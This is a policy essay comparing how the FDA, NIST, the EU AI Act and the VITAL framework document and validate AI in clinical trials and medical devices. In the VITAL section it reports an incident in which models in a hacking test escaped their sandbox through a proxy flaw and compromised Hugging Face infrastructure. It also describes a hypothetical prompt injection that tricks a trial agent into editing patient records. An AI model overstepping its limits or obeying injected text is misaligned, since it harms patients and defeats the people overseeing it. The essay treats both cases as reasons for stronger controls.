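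The right definition depends on how long the trial would otherwise keep people in hospital. If they would stay for 24 hours, a reaction at hour 50 would happen at home whatever the model predicted. That reaction counts only against the drug, so the regulator should compare the two models at 24 hours. If they would stay for three days, the regulator needs results for 72 hours, which A doesn't have.

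### A minimum evidence record

An outsider would need the record below to make all these corrections. It combines items from the FDA's draft, M15 and the draft Annex 22, and none of these documents contains every field.

| Field | What the sponsor records | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version, use, envelope, failure, rate and confidence | Work out which result would refute it |
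| Plan | The test method and acceptance criterion, with reasons and a date before the test | See whether the sponsor changed the criterion later |
| Argument | Why the test bears on the claim | Notice a result that supports some other claim |
| Test cases | Source, selection, exclusions and the number in each subgroup | Separate A's 420 participants from its 180 |
| Independence | How it kept the cases from developers, and how often it tested on them | Tell a first attempt from a twentieth |
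| Right answers | The reference method, its error rate and the follow-up period | Find the mismatch between 24 and 72 hours |
| Individual results | For each case, the model's output, the outcome and when it occurred | Recount the failures under another definition |
| Baseline | Results without the model | Judge whether the model contributes anything |
| Calculation | The confidence level, formula and code | Get the same bound from the same data |
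| Deviations | Every departure from the plan, including failed and abandoned tests | Ask what happened to the missing results |
| Decision | Who judged the model adequate and why, and what changed if it first fell short | Challenge the judgement separately from the data |

The sponsor still chooses the test. A sponsor that relied on a statistical certificate, such as the curve-based method for braking systems, would enter the curve and the check of its fit under "calculation". For a low-risk use, where the FDA may request minimal information, a regulator could accept a line or two for most fields.

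Individual results are the most useful part of the record and the most sensitive. Under the EMA's edition of M15, sponsors should submit the data and code behind their evidence or keep them available for regulators to review. Publishing individual results could expose health data and let other developers train their models on the test cases. A and B could give the regulator the full tables and publish only counts. If the counts were broken down by kidney function and day of reaction, anyone could recalculate the bounds.

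## How much can a common template fix without dictating methods?

A regulator could combine the fields for context of use, risk domains, operating envelope and evidence into a single form. The more the form specifies, the easier it is to compare two submissions, but if it specifies too much, the regulator ends up choosing the sponsor's tests. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution faced the same tradeoff long before AI.

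### Rules about means, results and management

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work they target. Technology-based rules, also called "command and control" or "means-based" (The Regulatory Review, *Types of Regulation*, 2016), target the work itself and specify the equipment or steps a company must use. Performance-based rules target the output and set a result the company must reach. Management-based rules target planning. They require a company to analyse its own risks and write procedures to control them, but let it choose the procedures.

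Earlier writers such as Breyer and Viscusi had mostly treated regulation as a choice between requiring particular technologies and requiring particular results. In 1982 Braithwaite described something close to management-based regulation, which he called "enforced self-regulation", and Bardach and Kagan called it "mandated self-regulation". Coglianese and Lazer worked out when management-based regulation is likely to do better than the alternatives. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) later examined the prospects and limits of rules about results.

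For the melanoma software, a technology-based rule might require every sponsor to test on the same 1,000 photographs. A performance-based rule might allow the software to miss at most 5% of melanomas. A management-based rule might require the sponsor to work out how the software could miss a melanoma, choose a test, set a limit and keep records.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, technology-based rules work badly when companies differ or their technology changes quickly. One required method won't suit every company, and it gives them less reason to look for a better one. The 1,000 test photographs might suit software for clinic cameras but not for phones, and sponsors who knew which photographs were in the test could train on them.

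Performance-based rules fail when the regulator can't measure the result at a reasonable cost. To enforce a 5% limit on missed melanomas, for example, somebody would have to find the melanomas in patients whom the software didn't flag. A uniform limit can also be too strict for some companies and too lenient for others.

Management-based rules are most useful where both problems occur, as they do with much AI. The rules fail if companies write plans that serve only their own interests, or don't carry them out. In Massachusetts, companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must plan how to use less, but the law doesn't require them to follow their plans. US meat plants have less freedom. They choose the limits for each critical point in their process, but they must keep extensive records, and inspectors can review those records and take their own samples.

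Coglianese and Lazer classify documentation duties by their purpose. If the purpose is to inform people, the regulator can either specify the means, such as the exact wording of a label, or require the company to convey the information and let it choose how. If the purpose is to make managers pay attention to the harm their company does, the duty is an elementary form of management-based regulation.

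A template for assurance claims can be strict about what sponsors report while leaving them room to choose how they test. For example, a regulator can require sponsors to enter the number of melanomas in a test in a particular box without dictating how they find the patients.

### The fields in NIST's draft

Amironesei and Dunietz's draft for NIST, published in July 2026 as NIST AI 300-1, contains one template for datasets and another for models. NIST calls it a "zero draft" because it is meant as raw material for a standard. The agency plans to revise it and then submit it to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards work. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

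In the draft, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The requirements bind only companies that claim to conform. The base templates require very little, but anyone can write a "profile" that adapts them to a sector, a type of model, a level of risk or a region. A profile can add fields or make existing ones stricter, but it can't relax the base template. The draft includes a default profile for each template.

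| Main field | Dataset: base | Dataset: default profile | Model: base | Model: default profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Sometimes required |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | No such field | No such field |
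| Design | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The templates are stricter about where information goes. If a document contains information that matches a field, it must include that field and put the information, or a reference to it, there. Readers therefore know where to find the test results of two models, if both companies chose to report them.

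A company can leave out a recommended field and still truthfully claim to conform. The melanoma sponsor could meet the default model profile without reporting any test results. It would need little more than a description of the model, enough detail to identify it, a version number for the document and the licence terms. The profile is stricter about data, requiring an account of how the company checked the quality of any dataset with a defined task.

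The next table compares the parts of a testable claim with the closest fields in the default model profile.

| Part of the claim | Closest field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version identifier | Recommended if outsiders can access the model |
| Use | Intended task | Recommended if the model has a defined task |
| Envelope | Limitations; out-of-scope use | Limitations: recommended if the company knows of likely uses for which the model is technically unsuited. Out-of-scope use: optional |
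| Failure and its rate | Evaluation metrics and results | Recommended |
| Confidence | Evaluation reliability metrics | Optional |
| Evidence | Evaluation methodology; evaluation datasets | Recommended |
| Acceptance criterion | Performance metrics targeted | Optional |

The match in the last row is loose because a company could write there that it aimed for a low miss rate, without giving a number or showing that it chose the target before the test.

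The profile recommends the risk analysis field only if someone has already publicly documented harm and traced it to this model or a similar one. A company with a new kind of model could therefore skip the field, even though a regulator most needs the analysis before anyone has been hurt.

A regulator that adopted the templates could correct this with its own profile. It could require the evaluation field, add a subfield for the confidence level, and require a risk analysis for every model. Alternatively, it could keep the existing profile and make the recommended fields compulsory in its own conformity checks, which the draft allows.

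### Why NIST leaves so much optional

The base templates have to suit every kind of dataset and model, and fuller documents have costs. Amironesei and Dunietz describe several trade-offs with what they call informativeness:

- Judiciousness, or leaving out what is irrelevant, private or secret. Details of the training data help a buyer judge a model, but they may expose the people in the data.
- Comprehensibility. A long technical document can overwhelm readers who aren't experts.
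- Maintainability and manageable work. Staff have to write all this and keep it up to date.
- Freshness. The more a document contains, the sooner part of it is wrong.

If a record has 80 fields and each takes ten minutes to check, every new release adds more than 13 hours of work. A company that updates its model weekly would have to either assign someone to this for a third of their working week or let the record go out of date.

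The draft lets organisations settle these trade-offs according to their own objectives. That is reasonable for a voluntary public document but awkward for a regulator, because a sponsor with poor results for one group of patients could omit them and say it wanted to keep the document readable. The draft's recommendations concern public documents, though, and it says that records for regulators are expected to be fuller.

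One remedy in the draft is to write different versions for different readers, though this takes more work. A hospital could read two pages on the triage tool while the regulator receives the whole file. The regulator would then need to check that the two versions agree, especially after an update.

### Models without systems

NIST's templates don't cover whole AI systems, because the agency considers documentation at that level less mature and has left it to future work. This is a serious gap for assurance claims, since the context of use and the operating envelope are properties of a whole system.

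Suppose two clinics use the same melanoma model, and each tests it on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have melanoma. The first clinic sets a low alarm threshold, misses 4 melanomas and raises 240 false alarms. The second sets a high threshold, misses 20 melanomas and raises 40 false alarms. Because the model's architecture and parameters are identical, one model document could cover both clinics, even though patients at the second are five times as likely to have a melanoma missed.

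Amironesei and Dunietz report that NIST found no principled way to include some components, such as filters on a model's output, and leave out others, and they ask reviewers for suggestions. A sector regulator has an easier task because it can start from a particular use. For skin-lesion software, it could add fields for the camera, the threshold and the person who sees the alarm, without deciding what counts as a system for other uses.

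### Annex IV of the EU's AI Act

Article 11 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk AI to prepare technical documentation for the whole system before it goes on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* page explains that the documentation must give authorities and notified bodies (organisations that assess products before sale) the information they need to judge compliance. Unlike NIST's templates, this requirement is legally binding, and the documentation is mainly for officials.

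The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, a list of nine points that apply where relevant to the system:

1. A general description, including the intended purpose, version, hardware, connected software and user interface
2. The design and development process, including data, human oversight, cybersecurity and testing
3. How the system works and how people monitor and control it, including its accuracy for specific groups and foreseeable risks
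4. Why the performance metrics are appropriate
5. The risk management system
6. Changes over the system's life
7. The harmonised standards the provider applied, or a detailed description of its own solutions
8. The EU declaration of conformity
9. The plan for monitoring the system after release

The second point includes test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A provider that ran a test several times would therefore have to keep more than the best result. The annex covers much of what a reader needs to reconstruct a context of use, and some of the envelope. But it doesn't define "accuracy" or expressly require a confidence level or an acceptance criterion chosen before the test, so two providers could meet every point and still report figures that can't be compared.

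Harmonised standards are supposed to supply more of the detail. European standards bodies write them, and the Commission then checks whether they reflect the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers gain a presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard in this series, EN 18286, which covers quality management, including how a company governs, documents and controls its AI work. It is therefore closer to a management-based rule than to a common test.

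The EU postponed these duties partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered through EU product laws. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. For some years, a buyer may therefore find a full file for a new product and none for an older competing one.

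### What the FDA asked, and what it heard

Templates also have to work for sponsors that use AI developed by others. In April 2026, when the FDA sought comments on its proposed pilot for AI in early clinical trials, it asked which metrics could assess transparency and explainability for different audiences, and whether any would suit "both sponsor-developed and proprietary systems". It also asked what to compare AI-supported trials with, such as past trials, current trials without AI, or simulations.

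*FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that almost 240 organisations and individuals responded to the FDA about the pilot. The drug lobby group PhRMA wanted the FDA to judge each AI tool by its purpose and to consider whether anyone had already assessed it for the proposed context of use. It also suggested using the pilot to find ways to help sponsors choose third-party tools. The biotechnology group BIO complained of poorly defined performance metrics and asked how much documentation would show alignment with NIST's risk framework. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy proposed a few consistent core metrics, including trial efficiency, the quality and timeliness of decisions, and the validity of the AI system.

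Unlearn's *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early-phase trials* (2026) called for clear rules at the start on how to interpret trial data, and for a pilot that suits sponsors with different levels of technical experience. (Unlearn sells AI for clinical trials, so it has a commercial interest in the pilot.)

None of the responses that Al-Faruque describes includes a metric of explainability for both kinds of system. A tester could get such a metric by measuring what people can do with an explanation. For example, the tester could insert 100 wrong dose recommendations into a system's output and count how many the trial's doctors catch. If they catch 60 without the system's explanations and 80 with them, the explanations help. The tester would not need the model's weights, so the sponsor could run the same test on its own model and on a vendor's. A regulator couldn't learn from the result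 what data the vendor used for training, so the template would still need a separate field for that.

### Cost, secrecy and drift

Filling in a template takes a larger share of staff time at small sponsors. If a full record takes 400 hours, that is about 4% of a year's work at a company with five employees, but about 0.04% at one with 500. Small companies are also less likely to have specialists who can complete the record.

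The EU lets small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The Commission must create a form for this, and notified bodies must accept it, but the Commission does not appear to have published it yet. Annex IV itself only lists the information required, so small companies using the form may end up with more comparable records than large ones.

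The FDA's draft guidance scales its requests to model risk. A sponsor's size is a poor guide to how much evidence a regulator needs, because a start-up's dosing software can injure a patient as badly as a large company's. A regulator could set evidence requirements by risk and still give smaller sponsors more help. The Milken Institute's *Request for Information on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*, a comment letter to the FDA, recommends tiered technical assistance so that less well-equipped trial sites can take part.

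The letter also cites research that about 30% of the procedures in clinical trials are non-core or non-essential, and proposes measuring what share of the data collected has a documented use in a decision. A regulator could apply the same measure to its own form. If reviewers can't name a decision that depends on a field, the regulator should drop it.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because some of the most useful details, such as the source of the training data, also help competitors. The usual solution is confidential filing. The FDA accepts two copies of comments on its pilot, a complete one for its staff and a redacted one for the public. Sponsors could file assurance records the same way, and vendors of foundation models could send confidential files directly to the regulator.

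But secrecy removes a source of pressure. Coglianese and Lazer point out that Massachusetts companies keep their plans for reducing toxic chemicals confidential, so local communities can't use the plans to press for improvements. A regulator can limit this loss by deciding in advance which fields are always public. The version, use, number of test cases and number of failures rarely reveal how a model works, but they are the fields a sponsor has most reason to hide after a bad result if it chooses what to redact.

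A template can also end up dictating a method unintentionally. NIST's default profile calls for results "particularly on established benchmarks". A sponsor with a better test for its own product may run the benchmark anyway, because a blank field looks suspicious. Annex IV creates a stronger incentive, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard can list it, but one that doesn't must describe its own solution in detail. If listing the standard takes an hour and writing the description takes two weeks, most companies will follow the standard even when another method would suit their product better.

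Lawmakers often respond with an "or equivalent" clause, which lets a sponsor use another method if it serves the same purpose. Annex IV has this effect because it accepts a provider's own solutions. Such a clause keeps other methods legal, but using them still takes more work than using the standard one. A regulator could narrow that difference by requiring all sponsors, including those who use the standard test, to explain why their test suits their use. Annex IV already requires this for performance metrics.

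Equivalent protection also doesn't guarantee comparable records. The EU's 2026 amendments let the Commission limit some AI Act duties where a product law protects people equally well. The makers of two equally safe products could then document that safety differently. This matters little if nobody needs to compare the products, but it could be a nuisance when both contain the same AI component.

### Which fields to fix

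Coglianese and Lazer's test for technology-based rules is whether companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all. The test also works for individual template fields. Every sponsor can report a version number in the same way, so a regulator can fix that field for everyone. Sponsors of skin-lesion software can share a definition of a missed melanoma, but that definition would be useless for side-effect reports. Two makers of skin-lesion software may still need different tests if one product uses clinic photographs and the other uses phone pictures.

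| Subject | Fix for everyone | Define by sector | Leave to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Version of each component | Which components to include | Architecture and training method |
| Context of use | The decision, the output and what staff do with it | Which wrong decisions to consider | How the system fits into daily work |
| Risk domains | The answers "assessed", "not applicable" and "not assessed" | The list of domains | The test for each, and any extra domains |
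| Envelope | The labels "tested", "assumed" and "excluded" | The dimensions, and what counts as expected use | The limits along each dimension |
| Results | Numbers of cases and failures, confidence level and formula | What counts as a failure, the follow-up period and the subgroups | The test method and any further measures |
| Plan | Its date, the acceptance criterion and all deviations | Any maximum failure rate | The reasons for the method, or a stricter criterion |
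| Monitoring | Who is responsible and what triggers a retest | Which incidents to report | The monitoring tools |

The form should ask for counts rather than percentages, so that readers can calculate the upper bound on a failure rate as well as the rate itself.

Definitions by sector would also prevent the mismatch in the Drug A example, where one company counted reactions for 24 hours and the other for 72. But somebody has to write them, and large companies can usually spare more staff for that work than small ones. A regulator could publish a draft definition, test it on past submissions from companies of different sizes, and see whose results it changes.

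The acceptance criterion is the hardest field to standardize. The form can require every sponsor to state one before testing. But a common maximum failure rate is a performance-based rule, which makes sense only where the regulator can measure failures reliably. Biopsies and follow-up make that possible for melanoma. For a rare reaction that happens at home, the regulator may have to accept a limit the sponsor proposes and judge the sponsor's reasons for it.

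## What changes for AI agents and general-purpose models?

A template with fixed fields works best for software that does one thing. The hospital triage tool can output only a number from 1 to 5, so a regulator can infer most of what could go wrong from its context of use. A regulator can infer less about products built on general-purpose language models, and least about AI agents, which plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out.

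Suppose a drug company is running a trial at 40 hospitals and wants an agent to collect missing data. The company describes the context of use as "obtains missing data from trial sites". The agent looks for gaps in the trial database, emails the hospitals, reads the replies and passes the answers to a data manager.

This description is incomplete. Hospital staff can write anything in a reply. If a nurse explains that a patient missed a visit because of chest pain, the agent has received a possible side-effect report, and the description doesn't cover what it should do next. The agent's database account may allow it to do more than read. Another company owns the agent's language model and may change it.

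Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) is a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper. The FDA thinks open-ended inputs, multiple subtasks, variable outputs, and changes to the model, prompts or guardrails can make it harder to confine a medical device to its intended use.

Variable outputs also make test results harder to compare. Suppose two agents each handle 950 of 1,000 test emails correctly. One fails on the same 50 every time, while the other has a 5% chance of failing on any email. If testers run every email ten times, the first agent still fails on only 50 emails, but the second fails at least once on about 400. The first agent's sponsor may be able to work out what the 50 emails have in common and exclude such emails from the operating envelope. The second agent's sponsor can't do this, because the failures aren't tied to particular kinds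 of email. Sponsors therefore need to report how many times they ran each case.

Errors can also build up over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time.

### Testing the steps as well as the answer

Burugupalli and colleagues published VITAL ("Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence"), a framework for AI agents in drug development, in November 2026. Most of the researchers work for the drug company AstraZeneca, the clinical research company IQVIA or the chipmaker NVIDIA, and one is at the University of California, Irvine. VITAL is a research proposal, so nobody has to follow it.

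Under VITAL, testers examine an agent's trajectory (the full sequence of steps it took) as well as its final output. For example, in a system that ranks hospitals as trial sites, one component may read the trial's requirements correctly and another may find the right figures on past recruitment. But if the hand-off between components omits each hospital's current capacity, the ranking will be misleading, and a reviewer who sees only the ranking may find it plausible.

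VITAL has four layers:

1. Frame the context and risk. The company states the users, the objective, the permitted data, the prohibited actions and the points where a person takes over, then rates the risk.
2. Establish controls. There are eight sets, which range from data governance to supplier management. They include giving the agent only the permissions it needs.
3. Validate behaviour. Testers examine planning, tool use, retrieval of information, coordination within and between agents, and interaction with people.
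4. Document the evidence. The company compiles a record whose depth depends on the risk.

Human review belongs to the second and third layers. The company has to test whether the review works, not just cite it as a reason for a low rating. Burugupalli and colleagues consider review effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A reviewer who approves the final output may be unable to see an omission from an early step, while one who approves only the initial plan has little control over what the agent does later.

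### What an agent may do and what it can do

The risk rating starts with a ladder of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | Searches the text of a trial protocol |
| 2 | Summarises it | Extracts the schedule of visits |
| 3 | Points out patterns without ranking them | Notes that a trial involves many procedures |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Classifies feasibility by set thresholds |
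| 5 | Recommends, and a person decides | Ranks possible endpoints for a trial |
| 6 | Recommends in light of changing circumstances | Ranks sites by staffing and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
| 8 | Plans and carries out steps towards a goal | Works through open monitoring findings until they are closed |
| 9 | Balances competing goals | Divides monitoring effort by cost, speed and risk |
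| 10 | Changes its own decision rules over time | Updates its feasibility scoring as it learns |

Companies are supposed to choose the level based on an agent's effective autonomy, meaning the actions it could plausibly take through its tools, accounts and network connections if a control failed or an attacker took over. Nominal autonomy covers only the actions the normal workflow permits.

The data-chasing agent is nominally at level 7 because it sends routine emails. But suppose its database account can edit trial records, and only an instruction in its prompt forbids this. A hospital's reply could contain text that tricks the agent into "correcting" a patient's results. An assessor who considers what the agent can reach would have to count those edits, even if the agent has never made one.

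Burugupalli and colleagues support this approach with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI reported that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models exploited an unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test environment was supposed to prevent that. Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that companies should treat such barriers as fallible and include test environments, network routes and login credentials in their validation.

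This way of rating gives sponsors a useful incentive to restrict what an agent can do. If the drug company replaces the agent's account with a read-only one, it shortens the list of reachable actions, which a stricter instruction in the prompt would not do.

### Do equal scores mean equal risk?

VITAL turns the level into a score:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

A is the level on the ladder. Reversibility is 1 if people can easily undo the agent's actions, 1.25 if they can partly undo them, and 1.5 if undoing them is difficult. Transparency uses the same three values, with 1 for an agent whose work people can fully reconstruct. Patient impact is 1 for no plausible effect, 1.25 for an indirect effect, 1.5 for an effect on who can join a trial, and 3 for direct care or safety-critical action.

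A score below 5 is Low, 5 to under 10 is Moderate, 10 to under 20 is High, 20 to under 35 is Very High, and 35 or more is Critical. Patient impact also sets a minimum rating. A simple search tool that finds dosing instructions for a doctor at the bedside might score 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, which is Low, but the minimum for direct care raises it to Very High.

One of the worked examples is an AstraZeneca system that studies how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. A planner breaks a research question into steps, other components query databases and run the statistics, and the system writes a report. It gets level 8 because it plans its own way to a goal. That 8 is multiplied by 1 because people can reject or rerun the analysis, by 1 again because the system's records let them reconstruct each run, and by 1.25 because the report may indirectly influence the company's trials. The resulting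 score of 10 is the lowest that counts as High.

Burugupalli and colleagues describe the multipliers as illustrative and let organisations set their own. They also tried two other sets of values. One of them, the "compressed" set, has smaller gaps between values and changes three of the four categories:

| Application | Original multipliers | Compressed multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and treatment study | 10.0, High | 8.8, Moderate |
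| Choosing trial sites | 6.9, Moderate | 6.1, Moderate |
| Rescuing slow recruitment | 11.7, High | 8.0, Moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 30.4, Very High | 17.6, High |

The first and third applications also swap places in the ranking. So two sponsors that use different multipliers may disagree about which of two agents is riskier, even if they agree on every fact about both.

Sponsors may also report the same score for different risks. Suppose Sponsor A uses the original multipliers, Sponsor B uses the compressed ones, and both report 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10. The 1.25 stands for an indirect effect on patients in A's calculation, but for an effect on who can join a trial in B's. A would have scored that second effect as 1.5.

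A regulator could fix the multipliers for everyone, but assessors would still have to choose the levels. The site-selection system also coordinates several components and tools, but it gets only level 5.5 (VITAL allows half-steps) because it recommends sites and doesn't act on its recommendations. Another assessor could reason that the disease study only produces a report and give it level 5.5 as well, which would make its score 6.9, or Moderate.

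A third assessor might score the disease study higher. VITAL rates risk before controls, but the study's multipliers are low partly because of two controls: people review its work, and the system keeps full records. Without credit for those controls, reversibility and transparency could each be 1.5, and the score would be 22.5, or Very High. The same system could therefore fall into three categories under one set of multipliers.

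Multiplying the factors also assumes that each has the same effect regardless of the others, which Burugupalli and colleagues doubt. Poor transparency, for example, may matter more when an action is hard to undo than when the agent only gives advice.

The score is still useful inside one company, where the same people can rate every agent the same way and decide which to test first. The facts behind the ratings are again more useful for comparing sponsors, and VITAL's ten evidence categories cover most of them.

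| Category | Contents |
|---|---|
| Context-of-use specification | Purpose, users, permitted data, decisions and boundaries |
| Governance operating model | Who approves, oversees and handles exceptions |
| Data specification | Where the data come from, their quality and who can access them |
| Design specifications and controls | Each agent's role, tools, permissions and blocked actions |
| Validation and revalidation protocol | Tests, acceptance criteria and what triggers a retest |
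| Validation evidence package | Results, expert assessments, deviations and conclusions |
| Traceability and logging specification | What the system records so that others can reconstruct a run |
| Operational monitoring plan | Measures, alert thresholds and control of updates |
| Third-party dependency register | Outside models, tools and data, who is responsible for them, and fallbacks |
| Transparency and auditability specification | How an independent reviewer can see what the system did and why |

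### How far anyone has tested VITAL

The team reviewed 113 sources and compared existing rules and standards with what agents need. They found that these covered intended use, data governance and monitoring well, but had gaps in controls on agents' design and in how to reconstruct an agent's steps. Between January and March 2026 they interviewed 18 experts they had selected for relevant experience. The experts agreed that checking outputs in isolation isn't enough and that oversight should increase with risk.

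The team then applied VITAL to four uses. The disease study and site selection are real AstraZeneca systems, which the team describes only in outline to protect commercial secrets. The other two are illustrations. This work gives reasons for the topics VITAL covers, but none of it shows that the score is accurate or that two people would reach the same score.

The team plans to study that over 12 to 18 months, with three to five systems at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and possibly other organisations. They will measure how often independent assessors choose the same risk category, and how many known failure types the tests detect. They also suggest changing a system's model, tools or permissions and asking assessors to rate it again, without telling them whether the change should matter. That would be a good test of whether the score reflects the changes that should matter. It would be more convincing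 if some of the assessors came from companies that hadn't helped write the framework.

### The FDA's discussion paper

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026, is at an even earlier stage. The agency stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the ideas fit within its legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach would almost certainly need changes to the law. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That could take a while. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices preceded the main guidance by years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated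 Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Regulators have few precedents. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, mentions UpDoc as a possible exception. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 for a narrow use of a language model under a clinician's supervision.

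The FDA proposes to rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence run from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics explains that advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high even though it is only information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting emergency stroke treatment if both were done without supervision.

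These axes resemble the two factors in model risk, model influence and decision consequence, but the first axis now describes what the software does rather than how much other evidence there is. The FDA would also look at how a conversation might develop. A chat product for people with diabetes could begin by explaining what insulin does and end by suggesting a new dose. That suggestion would be just as directive if the product also told the patient to talk to a doctor.

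The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). One of the longer public responses is *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. This business lobby's members include device makers and developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The Chamber supports the two axes but objects that the FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a device on either. Companies could describe similar devices differently, and reviewers would have no common standard to correct them. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine.

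It also raises the concern that a small difference in how a company describes a device could greatly increase what the FDA requires, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries. AstraZeneca's disease study shows how this could happen, since it scored 10 and any lower score would move it to a lower category.

The Chamber disagrees with the FDA more directly about products for patients. The FDA suggests that these products may carry more risk because patients often can't recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber doesn't want regulators to presume this, because a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment differs greatly from one that recommends changing a dose today. If sponsors stated in the context of use who sees the output and what that person does next, a reviewer could tell these two tools apart without presuming higher risk.

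### An exam for AI devices

The FDA's idea for testing before release comes from the way medicine licenses doctors, who are not tested on every case they might meet. If a device accepts any question, sponsors cannot test every possible one, so the FDA would have them test a sample of abilities, which it calls competencies, and then confirm the results in more realistic settings.

The first part has ten elements in four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, generalisability and agentic behaviour. A safety test might check whether a product stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and would also count needless refusals as failures. Tests of an agent would also check whether it stops for human approval before taking an irreversible action. Sponsors would choose the elements that suit the device's use and risk, fix the acceptance criteria beforehand, and use graders, whether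 people or language models, that are independent of both the sponsor and the model's developer.

For the second part, the FDA lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care while hiding its outputs
- conversations with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
- a prospective study, which not every device would need

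Sponsors would test the finished product as they intend to deploy it, not the language model alone.

Innolitics reports that the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would give reviewers scores they could compare across products. The FDA also recognises that the questions in a public benchmark may have been in a model's training data, may be so easy that every product scores near the top, or may not represent real patients.

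The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because a general claim of competence could imply human-like abilities that the device lacks. It wants sponsors to show how a device performs on specific tasks under its intended conditions. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the FDA would already match the elements to the intended use. But the Chamber has a point about the limits of generalizing from a score. Regulators can reasonably expect a doctor who passes an exam to handle related questions that weren't on it, since doctors have broadly similar training. They have much less reason to expect this of a language model, which may answer a hard question correctly and then fail on an easier one. A shared exam would show which of two products scored higher on it, but each sponsor would still need evidence for its own product's intended use.

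### Less evidence before release, more after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the sponsor does more monitoring afterwards. The sponsor might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade and proposed it to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring continues for as long as people use the product. It also expects the trade to save money for sponsors, who are its customers.

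Monitoring reliably detects rare errors only if the sample is large. Suppose a product holds 100,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, or about 100 a month. If clinicians review 500 conversations chosen at random, there is a 61% chance that they will see none of these errors. The sponsor therefore has to report the sample size, as with any test. Any errors that monitoring does detect have already reached patients.

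### When another company owns the model

A sponsor can test its finished product without knowing how the underlying model works, but it would need that knowledge to explain some of the results. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an outside model may influence when a product refuses to answer, which content it allows and how it formats its output.

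The FDA has proposed a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information, and sponsors could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like these files to cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, safeguards, audit logs, and commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each sponsor would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

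If two sponsors build on the same model, a shared file would give the FDA one description of it instead of two partial ones. Reviewers could then concentrate on what each sponsor added. The benefit is smaller when the sponsors use different models and only one developer has filed. The FDA would then know more about one product for reasons unrelated to its quality, and might be tempted to treat the other sponsor as riskier.

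The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose, and asks what would make the files useful despite this. Innolitics suggests that developers could use them to attract healthcare customers. That seems plausible for a developer that wants to sell to device makers, but less so for one that earns almost all its revenue elsewhere.

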